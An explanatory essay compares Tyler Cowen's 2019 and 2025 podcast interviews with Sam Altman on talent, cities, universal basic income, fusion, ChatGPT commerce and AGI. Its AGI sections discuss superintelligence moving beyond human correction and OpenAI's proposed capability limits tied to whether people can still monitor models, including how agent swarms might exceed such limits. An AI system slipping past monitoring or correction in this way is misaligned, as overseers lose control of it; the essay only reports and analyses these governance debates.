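# Tyler Cowen's interviews with Sam Altman on Conversations with Tyler, 2019 and 2025

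## The two interviews, and what Altman said about talent and cities

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has interviewed Sam Altman twice on *Conversations with Tyler*, the podcast that the university's Mercatus Center produces. They first spoke before an audience in San Francisco on 28 January 2019, when Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds very young start-ups in batches. That interview came out as episode 61 on 27 February. They spoke again in Berkeley on 17 October 2025, by which time Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The second interview came out as episode 259 on 5 November.

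Conversations with Tyler posted full transcripts of both interviews, *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019) and *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). The first ended with a long round of audience questions, which drew some of Altman's bluntest answers. The second was part of the Progress Conference, which Cowen called "an amazing event" in *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman*, and only Cowen and Altman speak in its transcript. The release dates come from the podcast's feed, Conversations with Tyler (2019) and Conversations with Tyler (2025), which lists the later episode as Altman's "second appearance". There doesn't seem to be a third. The show's episode list had reached number 297 by 3 December 2026, and only two of its taglines fit Altman, though most entries don't name the guest.

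### The speakers, and OpenAI at each date

Cowen is friendly to business. Software Engineering Daily's *Big Business Tyler Cowen* (2019), another podcast interview, was about his book *Big Business: A Love Letter to an American Anti-Hero*. Altman grew up in St. Louis, studied computer science at Stanford, started a location-sharing company called Loopt, and became president of Y Combinator (YC) in 2014. Twice a year, YC invested $150,000 in each start-up in a large group, about 200 by 2019, and mentored them for three months. Airbnb and Dropbox went through the program. In March 2019, Y Combinator (2019) put the combined value of its companies at around $150 billion.

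OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory that aimed to build superhuman AI safely, and Altman told Cowen that it already took most of his time. VentureBeat's *Y Combinator president Sam Altman steps down to focus on OpenAI* reports that Altman was co-chair of OpenAI, which had started in 2015 with $1 billion in funding from YC's research arm and backers including Altman and Elon Musk.

Within six weeks of the recording, Altman's position had changed completely. On 14 February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the laboratory was withholding the full model for fear of misuse and releasing a much smaller one. Listeners who downloaded the episode on 27 February could have read about GPT-2, which had not been announced when the interview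 was recorded in January.

On 8 March YC announced that Altman would step down as president, stay on as chairman and spend more time on AI (Somerville, 2019). Three days later OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by its nonprofit, with Altman as chief executive. It had about 100 staff and no commercial products. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and any returns beyond that would go to the nonprofit. When Altman (2019) introduced Geoff Ralston as YC's new president on 20 May, he described his own remaining role as adviser, so the chairmanship had either ended quickly or never begun.

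Accounts differ on how voluntary Altman's exit from YC was. Al-Sibai, in *This Apparently Wasn't the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*, relayed a 2023 Washington Post report that Paul Graham, YC's founder, had fired him. Graham denied this on X in 2024, writing that YC had asked Altman to choose between the two jobs and would have accepted either choice. Either way, when Altman spoke in January 2019, he was still running YC but was about to leave, and his attention was mostly on AI. He told Cowen that anyone who shared his timeline for artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) would find it hard to think about much else. He added that he hadn't thought deeply about other problems for years, which bears on his comments about cities.

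In October 2025 Altman told Cowen that a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week. OpenAI announced another restructuring on 28 October, eleven days after the recording and eight days before the release. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and took a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%. The restructuring removed the 2019 cap on returns, and every shareholder now owns ordinary stock. The episode came out on the day a public dispute began over government support for OpenAI.

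Altman still ran OpenAI in September 2026, when he ruled out a stock-market listing that year (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* reported that the company was in early talks with investors that month about a private round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more.

### Backing people over ideas

Cowen opened the 2019 interview by asking what outsiders most often get wrong about venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies, most of which will fail. Altman replied that they think venture capitalists can see the future. He thought the way to do it well is to find talented and original people, fund them, and trust that they will "drift towards the right ideas".

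In judging talent, Altman put vision first, meaning something a founder feels compelled to make happen. Ten years earlier he would have ranked raw IQ highest. He put determination, which Graham called being "relentlessly resourceful", close behind vision. He also thought people underrate communication, because a founder spends so much of the job persuading others to join. When Cowen asked about fictional applicants, Altman said he would fund Luke Skywalker, who leaves his training before his teacher thinks he is ready, and that he preferred Batman to people who "just got lucky with superpowers".

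The other trait was speed. Years before, Altman had written a small program to compare how quickly YC's best founders, the ones running companies worth over a billion dollars, answered his emails with how quickly the bad ones did. He no longer remembered the exact figures, only that the difference was "minutes versus days". This is fairly weak evidence, because a founder whose company is going under has reason to put off answering an investor, so slow replies could be a symptom of failure as easily as a cause. Altman was sure of the correlation but less sure of the reason for it. He guessed that agility is about the only advantage a start-up has over a large company.

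Altman also said that most successful founders are "pretty smart, upper-middle-class people". They are rarely the children of the very successful, rarely born poor, and rarely clever enough to win a Fields Medal, a top mathematics prize. He called this a sad fact about the world. Cowen replied that talent may be spread evenly across countries, but upbringing is not, and that even immigrant founders such as Vitalik Buterin, the Russian-born creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, tend to have had the right sort of parents. Altman agreed, saying that the most important thing a founder can do is "to pick your parents well".

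That pattern has at least two explanations. A comfortable, loving home may make people better founders, or it may make them more likely to apply to YC and look good on the application form. Altman can't separate the two from his experience, because he mostly watched people who had already got through YC's selection process. He partly conceded this when Cowen asked about Aretha Franklin as a single teenage mother. Altman said he would fund her for her grit if she reached the interview, but that YC might well miss her earlier in the application process.

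Altman thought that YC stood out for its network effect, the gain in value that a group gets from each new member, rather than for its skill at spotting talent. He said plenty of other investors were as smart. YC's alumni, over 4,000 of them by March 2019, give one another advice, customers and staff, so YC becomes more useful as it grows. Other venture firms preach network effects to their start-ups but stay small themselves, in his view because growing would mean more work. He wanted YC to grow tenfold and then tenfold again.

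### Ten minutes with a founder

YC chose whom to fund in a ten-minute interview. The interviews had once lasted about an hour, and Altman had come to think that five minutes would usually be enough. He reasoned that someone who has met thousands of founders and watched what became of them can quickly recognize determination, clarity and a sense of purpose. As far as he knew, YC had "never made a big mistake at that stage". He acknowledged that a single short meeting gives only one sample of a person's rate of improvement, which he considered the most important thing to judge, but he thought practice makes up for most of that.

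Altman thought YC's errors came earlier, when it screened written applications. Some 25,000 companies applied each year, and YC met about 2,000 of them, or 8%. He was sure that it was making a lot of mistakes among the rest, and he wanted to give all 25,000 a ten-minute interview. That would take more than 4,000 hours a year, compared with about 330 for the 2,000. YC's own figures for its winter 2019 batch are of the same order, with over 12,000 applicants and just over 200 companies funded, or about one in sixty.

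The trouble with "never made a big mistake" is that YC would see only one kind of mistake. If it funds a weak founder, the company fails publicly, but a strong founder it turns away may succeed years later with a different idea, and nobody keeps a reliable count of those. Turning away strong founders is the more expensive mistake because a handful of enormous successes pay for all the failures. YC loses $150,000 on a failed company but billions by missing the next Airbnb.

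The successes don't clearly show that the interview works either, because founders who pass it also get money, advice and the alumni network. If the network is as valuable as Altman says, it deserves some of the credit. YC could test the interview by funding a few randomly chosen founders it had just rejected and seeing how they did, but Altman mentioned no such experiment. Later that evening, he said of people's claims to have known all along that something would work, "It's almost always bullshit". The same doubt seems to apply to interviewers' memories of whom they spotted.

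Ten minutes could still be the right length if partners pick founders no better in an hour, because the same partners can meet six times as many people in short interviews. Altman expected most of YC's errors to be among the people it never meets. What YC did next gives this some support. It reported that 30% of the companies in the winter 2019 batch had come through Startup School, its free online course, and that it would from then on admit everyone who wanted to take the course.

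### Why Altman hates coworking spaces

An audience member asked for Altman's "anti-coworking spaces rant". Coworking spaces are offices shared by several small companies. Altman guessed that YC had roughly 16,000 imitators, all planning to improve on it by adding free office space. He thought that not having a shared office had done more to set YC apart than any other decision. YC brought its companies together once a week and otherwise left them alone.

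His main argument was that a shared office acts on ideas like a band-pass filter in electronics, which lets through the middle frequencies and blocks the highest and lowest. The best ideas sound bad at first, and four people in their own office can go on believing in one long enough to build it. In a shared office the neighbours laugh, and the founders retreat to something plausible that will never matter. Filtering out the very worst ideas doesn't make up for losing the best ones in a business where a few huge wins pay for everything. He added that the average level of ambition in these places is "incredibly low" and drags the good people down.

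Altman offered no figures, and his argument against coworking assumes that great and terrible ideas look alike to onlookers at the start. If they do, YC's interviewers should also struggle to tell them apart. Altman's answer is that YC judges the founder and lets the idea change. His case against coworking and his case for backing people therefore rest on the same assumption. Both also fit his wider worry about imitation. He told a doctoral student in the audience that nearly all physicists pursue a grand unified theory because other very smart physicists do.

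### Hiring at OpenAI in 2025

When Cowen asked about hiring again in 2025, Altman was recruiting people to design chips and consumer devices, and he was hiring more slowly. Hardware takes longer to develop, ties up more capital, and makes errors cost more, so he wanted to spend more time getting to know people before giving them a job. He said that "otherwise the theory is the same," meaning that he still looked for effective, fast-moving people, agreed with them on the goal, and let them work.

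This is less of a reversal than it looks. In 2019 he had said that most decisions in life are "two-way doors", meaning that they can be undone. Quick judgement suits an investor with 200 small bets in a batch, who can be wrong about most of them and still do very well. It was never obviously a method for hiring executives, since a company with one chip programme loses years if it picks the wrong person to run it.

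In other ways Altman kept his old habits. Cowen had visited the chipmaker Nvidia and found the people there less odd than OpenAI's and less often on Twitter. Altman said his chip team felt more like OpenAI's researchers than like a chip company. He didn't know whether that was a good sign, and he accepted that it carried "some risk". He also said the researchers work on what they want to, which is about as far as a company can go in backing people over ideas.

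He had a new test as well. Cowen asked whether he tried to tell how "AI-resistant" a clever recruit would be, and Altman said that he asks candidates how they use AI now. Someone who treats it as a better Google search gets a "yellow flag", though not a rejection. Someone who has thought seriously about what their working day will look like in three years gets a green one. Cowen objected that people will simply lie, since they know they are talking to OpenAI. Altman's reply told him what a good answer sounds like, which doesn't deal with the objection, and any candidate can now read it in the transcript. The email test was better in this respect, because the founders presumably didn't know that they were taking it. (Altman has since gone off email altogether. He called it "very bad", and OpenAI's workplace chat on Slack only somewhat better.)

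### San Francisco and the thirty clusters

Altman's view of San Francisco changed more than his view of talent. In 2019 an audience member asked about *Bowling Alone*, Robert Putnam's book on the decline of American community life. Altman didn't know the book, but he called San Francisco "an awful city for a sense of community". He said that where he grew up, nobody would walk past a person collapsed in the street. In San Francisco people did it on their way to work, and he had to look out for hypodermic needles when he took out the rubbish. He put much of the blame on a single industry that rewards wealth above everything else, and more of it on a city government too timid to build housing or offend vocal minorities. He also blamed the cold evenings, which he said kept people from sitting outside.

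He also thought that the Bay Area's hold on start-ups was weakening. Founders cluster there to be near investors, staff and other founders, but living costs kept rising, and he said that at some point, perhaps soon, "the costs will overcome that". He expected some 30 centres around the world rather than a single rival, each less dense than the Bay Area but large enough to sustain itself. Cowen was doubtful, saying that investors like their companies close by and that the price of land shows how much people will pay to be near each other. When Cowen asked what would change that, Altman mostly repeated his forecast. Altman judged how promising a city was by how many strangers there stopped him for a selfie.

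But in March 2019, six weeks after the interview, YC said it was looking for space in San Francisco to replace its base in Mountain View, farther south in Silicon Valley. It said the "center of gravity" for new start-ups had shifted over the previous five years, and that its Bay Area alumni disproportionately lived and worked in the city.

In 2025 Cowen asked whether San Francisco would remain the centre of AI, leaving China aside. "Yes, I think that's the default," Altman said. He now loved the city, and he warned that he wanted its comeback too much to judge it fairly. His two forecasts are compatible, because start-ups in general can spread to thirty cities while AI companies stay where they are. But the costs that he said in 2019 were pushing founders out should affect AI companies too, and he no longer expected them to drive the industry he knows best out of the city.

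### St. Louis, twice

In both interviews, Cowen asked Altman how he would spend a fixed sum to revive St. Louis. In 2019, when the sum was $200 million, Altman said that the city had lost momentum and then its talent, and that he would spend everything on bringing in a few high-growth start-ups. He would set up a venture fund with good partners and offer companies investment, perhaps at a higher valuation than they could get elsewhere, on condition that they moved to St. Louis. He would move enough of them into one part of the city at once for a network to form. He said that cities usually open a coworking space with free espresso instead, and that the results are "predictably awful".

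In 2025 the sum was $1 billion. Altman said he would start something like Y Combinator in St. Louis and get a lot of founders working on AI to move there. Cowen told him this was much the same answer he had given in 2019, with AI added. Altman hadn't remembered his earlier answer and took the match as "a good sign". It suggests that he sincerely holds the belief, and that nearly seven years of watching AI companies gather around San Francisco hadn't changed his mind. Cowen then asked whether the plan was working at cross-purposes, given how concentrated AI was in the Bay Area.

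Getting good founders to come and stay is probably a bigger obstacle to the plan than money. At YC's rate of $150,000 a company, even the original $200 million would have paid for more than 1,300 first investments. But the founders most willing to move for a better valuation are likely to be those who were getting least out of the Bay Area, and they can leave once the money is spent. When asked in 2019 what he had learned from Loopt, Altman said, "You cannot create a market that does not want organically to exist." A cluster that forms because one fund pays for it seems vulnerable to the same problem.

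In 2025, Altman defended the plan by saying that founders would come for him. He said it was unique to him and that others generally couldn't copy it. He thought he could do it, but allowed that this might be "hopelessly naive". If he is right, St. Louis might benefit, but a mayor in Cleveland or Detroit without a similar figure to attract founders would have little to copy.

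## What Altman said about AGI in 2019 and in 2025

Cowen asked Altman nearly the same question about St. Louis in both interviews, but his questions about AI were mostly different. In 2019, for example, he asked about universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions, and in 2025 he didn't. Altman's silence on a subject in 2025 therefore isn't a retraction, and only the subjects he discussed in both interviews can show a change of mind.

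### OpenAI's purpose

In 2019 Cowen described OpenAI as trying to prevent an odd sort of event, and asked how Altman could tell whether his money and time there were well spent. Altman didn't say how he measured that, but he said OpenAI was trying to make a good event happen more than to stop a bad one. The good event was the creation of superhuman AI, provided that it was safe, people kept their autonomy and "a governance system we like", and the benefits were fairly shared. He expected it to produce more economic growth than all earlier technology combined.

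In 2025 Altman said people had asked him why OpenAI bothered with ChatGPT when it could build AGI, use it to discover cures, fusion and cheap rockets, and license the results. He thought this was a fair question, because he expected such discoveries to eventually matter most and earn the most. But in his "most likely story", OpenAI puts "a really great superintelligence in the hands of everybody". (Superintelligence, the word he mostly used in 2025, means AI far more capable than any human.) OpenAI would make it cheap, connect it to people's other services and build devices for it, and its users would then "figure out how the world gets way better".

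Altman's aim was the same in both interviews, but in 2019 he talked about sharing out the benefits of AGI, which implies that somebody collects the gains and divides them. Under the 2025 plan, people get the tool and use it to make their own gains. That suits a company that sells access to the tool, but it leaves open what happens to people who get little out of it. Altman acknowledged that some people might only ever use it to book hotels.

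OpenAI's legal purpose has also stayed the same. Under its articles of incorporation, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, the purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The letter also quotes Altman's 2017 explanation that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". OpenAI now has ordinary shareholders, and in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's exclusive interview with Fortune's Alyson Shontell* (Shontell, 2026), Altman said he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development.

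He has also become less interested in the term AGI. In that interview, transcribed in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he accepted a definition of AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically viable work, but thought arguing over whether it had arrived could become pedantic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already declared that "the AGI era" had begun.

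### Who decides what superintelligence is for

Late in the 2019 interview, an audience member asked what people's most important work would be once AI could think better than they could. "Love, creativity, how we treat each other," Altman said, then added that he didn't know. He said people will make many decisions about how to build such a machine, but will make them only once. He pictured von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves as they spread through space, eventually getting too far away for any correction to reach them.

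Altman said of the decision, "I do know I should not get to make it by myself." He suggested that humanity as a whole might choose a deal in which people keep Earth and everything within 100 light years, and AI gets the rest of the universe. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so the human share would be tiny, but people could live in it as they wanted. Altman didn't say what would make the AI keep the deal. If the AI is much smarter than people, the terms have to be built into it from the start, so whoever builds it would again be making the decision.

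In his last question in 2025, Cowen asked Altman what he would most like an expert to help him resolve. Altman imagined a superintelligence that is finished, safety-tested and about to start improving itself and launching probes to the stars, and asked what prompt you should type in before it begins. He had come up with this question when someone going to see the Dalai Lama offered to pass on a question about AI. He meant it "spiritually, not literally", and he had no tentative answer.

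This was the same problem as in 2019, including the probes, and he was no closer to solving it. He didn't repeat that he shouldn't decide alone, but Cowen hadn't asked him who should decide. He had also given a fuller answer in 2023, in a joint statement with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that they wanted the public to set the limits and goals of these systems democratically, and users to have a lot of control within those limits.

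In 2026 Altman began to argue against the scenario of a single superintelligence. Cheeky Pint published an interview with him, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), on 29 October. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one AI with an IQ of a trillion. He reasoned that society is robust because many people collaborate and keep each other in check. He had once worried that AI was heading towards one centralized mind, but he now found teams of agents more promising.

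With a trillion AIs there is no single prompt to get wrong, so this is a real change from the scene Altman described to Cowen. But people can check each other partly because they differ, while a trillion copies of one company's model might all make the same mistake. Altman had told Cowen a year earlier that he worried about the whole world talking to one model.

### A few companies, or a limit for all of them

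Altman objected to control by a few owners as well as by a single machine. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) covers an August interview with the podcaster David Senra in which Altman said people should "deeply control the future". He thought fear of AI escaping control could lead to a handful of companies controlling it, because frightened people are willing to trade liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a dig at Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

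By October Altman was criticizing Anthropic by name. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with POLITICO, reports that he called it unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out the gains. He was describing a competitor's position, so his account should be treated with some caution, and OpenAI is also a San Francisco laboratory.

Altman presented OpenAI's staff with three ways of governing superintelligence that month, according to a report by The Information relayed in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). Governments could set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the main laboratories could merge, or one company could get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. He leaned towards the inspectorate and rejected dominance by one company. He also said that OpenAI couldn't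 give up its competitive position while it waited for the others to agree.

He and Brockman try to get round that in the proposal they published on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out its two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

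Altman's clearest reversal since the first interview is about AGI. In 2019 he took it for granted that AI would outstrip people. "The option space is big, but we won't be smarter," he told the audience. Even in October 2025, when Cowen asked for the best argument that AI wasn't a financial bubble, he pointed out that nobody knows how far past human intelligence it can go. He seems to find the new position uncomfortable. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) quotes him in December calling himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who cares more about people staying in control. He wasn't very confident that nothing would go wrong if companies let AI improve itself without restriction.

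As Constantin points out, the proposal leaves out where the first limit is, who checks, and what happens to a laboratory that ignores it. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggests, is also a problem because it scores how well a single model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put it forward a week earlier (Kahn's *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, 2026, covers his version). In the December interview (edited Chinese transcript in 凤凰网, *山姆奥特曼最新访谈*, 2026), Altman described swarms of 10,000 agents as an additional way to scale AI up. A swarm could presumably do things that no single copy can, with no change in the model's perplexity. So his trillion slightly superhuman AIs might each fall under the limit but together be far beyond people.

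### Work and income

In 2019, Cowen objected to universal basic income (UBI) because citizens hate the idea of immigrants getting money for free, so a country that adopted it might cut off immigration. Altman said he sympathized with this argument more than any other against UBI, since he thought only 5% of the founders Y Combinator wanted were in the United States and he would like the other 95% to come. He would still accept that tradeoff, because he thought UBI would give more people the security and education he had been lucky to have, and that as a matter of social justice it was "so obviously the right thing to do".

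Altman had little evidence about basic income in 2019. Finland's trial had run its full two years, but when an audience member asked about it, Altman thought the Finns had stopped it. Finland published the first results on 8 February 2019, eleven days after the recording. In the first year, the unemployed people who got the payment found no more work than a comparison group, though they reported better wellbeing. Results from a larger American trial, which Altman helped to fund, were published in 2024. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and they worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who got $50 a month. The researchers found no clear improvement in the quality of the recipients' jobs, a result that fell short of the "transformative" effect on human potential that Altman had predicted.

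In 2019, Altman didn't expect governments to introduce universal basic income soon, so he imagined bypassing them. A cryptocurrency could give every person on Earth a coin, and if everyone believed in it, the network could redistribute wealth "outside the control of any government", which he thought would be cool. Later that year, he co-founded the company behind Worldcoin, which began giving its own cryptocurrency in 2023 to people who let a device scan their irises.

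Asked about education, Altman said in passing that "if AI really does disemploy 80 percent of the world", perhaps every child could have a great teacher. The remark was conditional and hopeful, so it shouldn't count as a forecast of 80% unemployment.

In 2025 Altman told Cowen that he put "almost no probability mass" on a world in which AI does everything and nobody has any meaning. He said people are good at finding new games to play and new ways to be useful. They would use AI in new kinds of jobs or to do existing ones better, as Silicon Valley's programmers were doing, whose working day he said had changed completely within the year. But he saw a significant chance that the social contract would have to change a lot, and he didn't know how.

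The interviews aren't comparable on universal basic income itself. The vaguer talk of a social contract is compatible with a basic income and with many other things. Altman sounded more confident about work in 2025, but even in 2019 he hadn't predicted that people would have nothing to do.

Altman's statements in 2026 are more about access and independence than payments. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* commits the company to "distributing the benefits of this technology as widely as possible", an aim much less definite than a monthly cheque. Altman told Senra that AI was about to set off the greatest small-business boom ever, though he admitted that the economy was adapting more slowly than he had expected after GPT-4 in 2023. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) reports that in July he dismissed the idea of a four-hour working week and expected people to be busier in a world with superintelligence.

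By December Altman was criticizing his own industry for seeming to offer people material plenty in exchange for their freedom, which he compared to living as a contented pet. He called this the wrong direction as well as bad publicity. A basic income need not require people to give up their freedom, especially if voters control it. But the 2019 coin would have put a private network "more powerful than any government on Earth" in charge of redistribution, which is hard to reconcile with his more recent warnings about concentrated power.

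### Chess and poetry

Altman used chess to make different points in the two interviews. In 2019 Cowen suggested that people with devices attached might outcompete AI. Altman replied that for a short time a human and a computer together had beaten the best computer playing alone, with the computer offering six moves and the human picking one. Then the computers improved, and the human partner started making their play worse. He suspected that most mergers of people and machines would go the same way, because a brain has biological limits and a computer can keep getting bigger.

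In 2025 Altman said that top players know the computer is far better but don't much mind, and still become obsessed with beating "that dude sitting across from them". Both points can be true, because his earlier point was about who plays better and this one is about what people want to watch and do. People whose jobs depend on the quality of the result can't take much comfort from the 2025 point.

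Altman and Cowen disagreed about poetry. Cowen guessed that within a year OpenAI would have a model that could write a poem as good as the median poem by Pablo Neruda, the Chilean Nobel laureate. On a scale of 1 to 10, he expected AI poems to reach 8.8 within a few years and perhaps never a 10. "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care," Altman said. Cowen promised that he would care. Altman replied that Cowen would care about the technical achievement, but that people value great art partly because a person made it.

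Cowen based his case on how companies train and test models, often with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. A rubric can describe what good poems have in common, so training on it should produce good poems. But the greatest poems may be great in ways that no rubric covers, and more training on the rubric could then lead the model away from them. Altman answered that you don't have to be able to write a 10 to recognize one, and that recognition might be all the training needs. Cowen doubted that even recognition was available, because perhaps only humanity as a whole decides what is a 10, through a process that is "a little mysterious and history-laden". Altman thought that this process could still provide a training signal, whatever it was.

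Readers' judgements could provide a training signal, but probably a slow and sparse one, because training takes a great many judgements and readers may need decades to agree on which poems are great. Altman's two claims are also in tension. If part of what makes a poem a 10 is that a person wrote it, readers won't give an AI's poem a 10, and there will never be the signal he wants. He avoided this problem by specifying a 10 "on its technical merits", which is narrower than what Cowen was talking about.

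### Fusion and electricity

In January 2019, Altman said, "I believe we will get net-gain nuclear fusion working in the next decade." His test was that "we'll just get out more electrons than we put in". He said fusion might work in 2022, but the first commercial plant might not open until 2032 or later.

A breakthrough came in December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility, a US government laser laboratory in California, hit a fuel pellet with 2.05 megajoules of laser light and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. Physicists call that net gain. But the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, and the experiment generated no electricity, so it fell far short of Altman's test. When he spoke to Cowen again in October 2025, no fusion machine had produced more electricity than it used. The decade in his forecast ends in January 2029. Altman also has a financial stake in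 the forecast because he has invested heavily in Helion, a fusion company that agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with power from 2028.

In 2025 Altman was still "very much" bullish on fusion, and energy had become a more urgent problem for him. When Cowen asked why the industry doesn't just make more GPUs, the chips that run AI, Altman said, "Because we need to make more electrons." He expected natural gas to ease the shortage in the short term, and fusion and solar to dominate in the long term. In the July 2026 interview he changed the order of the bottlenecks, putting transistors, meaning the capacity to make chips, ahead of electricity.

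Cowen worried both times that people would reject anything nuclear. In 2019 Altman blamed poor intuition about risk and the image of the mushroom cloud over Japan. In 2025 he said fusion power might be a hard sell at the same price as gas but would spread very fast at a tenth of the price. He didn't know at what price in between the public would accept it.

### GPT-6 and science

In October 2025 Altman said that GPT-5 was the first model to show a glimmer of AI doing new science, in "very tiny things" such as an idea or some help with a paper. He compared this to GPT-3, which had given the first glimmer of a machine that could pass for human in conversation. He said there was "a chance" that GPT-6 would be as big a leap for science as GPT-4 had been for conversation, and that a laboratory with GPT-6 should start by typing in the research questions it was stuck on. Cowen asked whether scientists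 might have GPT-6 that year, and Altman said no.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* the next day. Within a week, an OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The system wasn't the version of GPT-6 available to the public, and Fortune describes it as unreleased. Altman said he hadn't expected the advance so soon.

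Altman was therefore right that the leap was close, and if anything too cautious about its size, but he was less right about where it would come from. *The Gentle Singularity*, his essay from June 2025, forecast only that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", without tying this to a particular model, and that forecast has held up better. Part of the gain also seems to come from how much computing OpenAI uses on a question. According to Cheeky Pint's summary of the October interview, computing at the time of use makes large swarms of agents possible. Altman said in December that 10,000 agents can work on one problem without a leader, and that they drop an idea as soon as they find a better one. A laboratory that followed his advice and typed its hardest question into GPT-6 would have had a weaker system than the one that solved Navier–Stokes, and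 probably far fewer agents working on the question.

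## Trust in ChatGPT, and whether AI could change minds by accident

In the summer of 2025, Cowen travelled through France and Spain with his wife and used GPT-5 to find every hotel after the first and almost every meal. He booked the hotels elsewhere, so OpenAI earned nothing from the bookings. Cowen told his wife that this "just seems wrong", and he asked Altman how it would work in future.

### Why people trust a product that makes mistakes

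Altman began by saying that OpenAI had been puzzled to hear people keep naming ChatGPT as the product they trusted most from any big technology company, even when it made up facts more often than it did by 2025. He thought the reason was how the companies make money. "Ads on a Google search are dependent on Google doing badly," he said, reasoning that nobody would pay for a place above the best answer. ChatGPT may get things wrong, he said, but it is "at least trying to give you the best answer".

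This is a little unfair to Google. A good new hotel may buy an ad because it doesn't rank high in search results yet, and a hotel that already ranks first may buy one to keep a rival from appearing above it. Altman also said that ChatGPT's users were paying for it, "or hopefully, all are paying it", although most used the free plan.

Altman then applied the argument to hotels. He said that if ChatGPT took money to rank a worse hotel above a better one, that would be "probably catastrophic" for its relationship with the user. He thought it was "probably okay" for OpenAI to take a cut when ChatGPT shows its honest guess at the best hotel and the user books it with one click, as long as OpenAI takes the same cut from every hotel.

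Taking the same percentage from every hotel reduces OpenAI's temptation to favor some over others, but doesn't remove it. If every hotel pays 10%, OpenAI earns €30 from a €300 room and €10 from a €100 room, so it still gains when ChatGPT recommends the expensive one. It earns nothing from a hotel outside the scheme, however good the hotel is. Users therefore depend on Altman's other condition, that the fee has no influence on the recommendation, and they can't see whether OpenAI keeps to it.

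Cowen wasn't worried about bribery, but he doubted that OpenAI could charge much commission, because a traveller could find the best hotel with GPT-7 and then have a "stupider service" book it for almost nothing. OpenAI could charge no more than the cheapest booking agent, even though it would have paid for the model that found the hotel. Altman more or less accepted this, and said that the way to make money from the world's smartest model was "certainly not hotel booking". He expected margins to fall on most goods and services, and was happy about it.

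### How shopping and advertising turned out

Altman told Cowen that OpenAI's "recent commerce thing" already followed the spirit of his hotel example. He meant Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) had announced it less than three weeks earlier. Merchants would pay a small fee on each sale, and OpenAI promised that the fee wouldn't affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, their ranking depended partly on whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI said this was to improve the user's experience, and one-tap buying is convenient, but a merchant could still rank higher by joining a scheme that paid OpenAI, which doesn't fit Altman's condition.

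The scheme did poorly. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart's conversion rate was three times lower when checkout took place inside ChatGPT than when shoppers were sent to Walmart's own site. In March 2026 OpenAI shifted its effort to helping people find products, and TechInformed quotes it as saying that the first version of Instant Checkout lacked "the level of flexibility" it wanted. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* now lists availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or main seller as ranking factors, and no longer mentions checkout. The shopping results are therefore closer to Altman's principle than they were when he stated it, partly because the commissions were disappointing.

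Hotels have mostly settled on what Cowen did on his holiday, which was to find a hotel in ChatGPT and book it elsewhere. The French group Accor put an app in ChatGPT in January 2026 that shows rooms and rates but sends guests to Accor's own platform to book, according to The Hotel Blueprint's *AI and Hotel Distribution in 2026* (2026). Radisson and Motel 6 launched apps in July that don't take payment either, according to Constantin's *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (2026), which cites Accenture research in which only 9% of people wanted AI to buy things for them. OpenAI hasn't given up on purchases, and in November it announced a wallet that lets AI agents pay with the user's approval, at first only for US subscribers to its expensive Pro plan (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026)).

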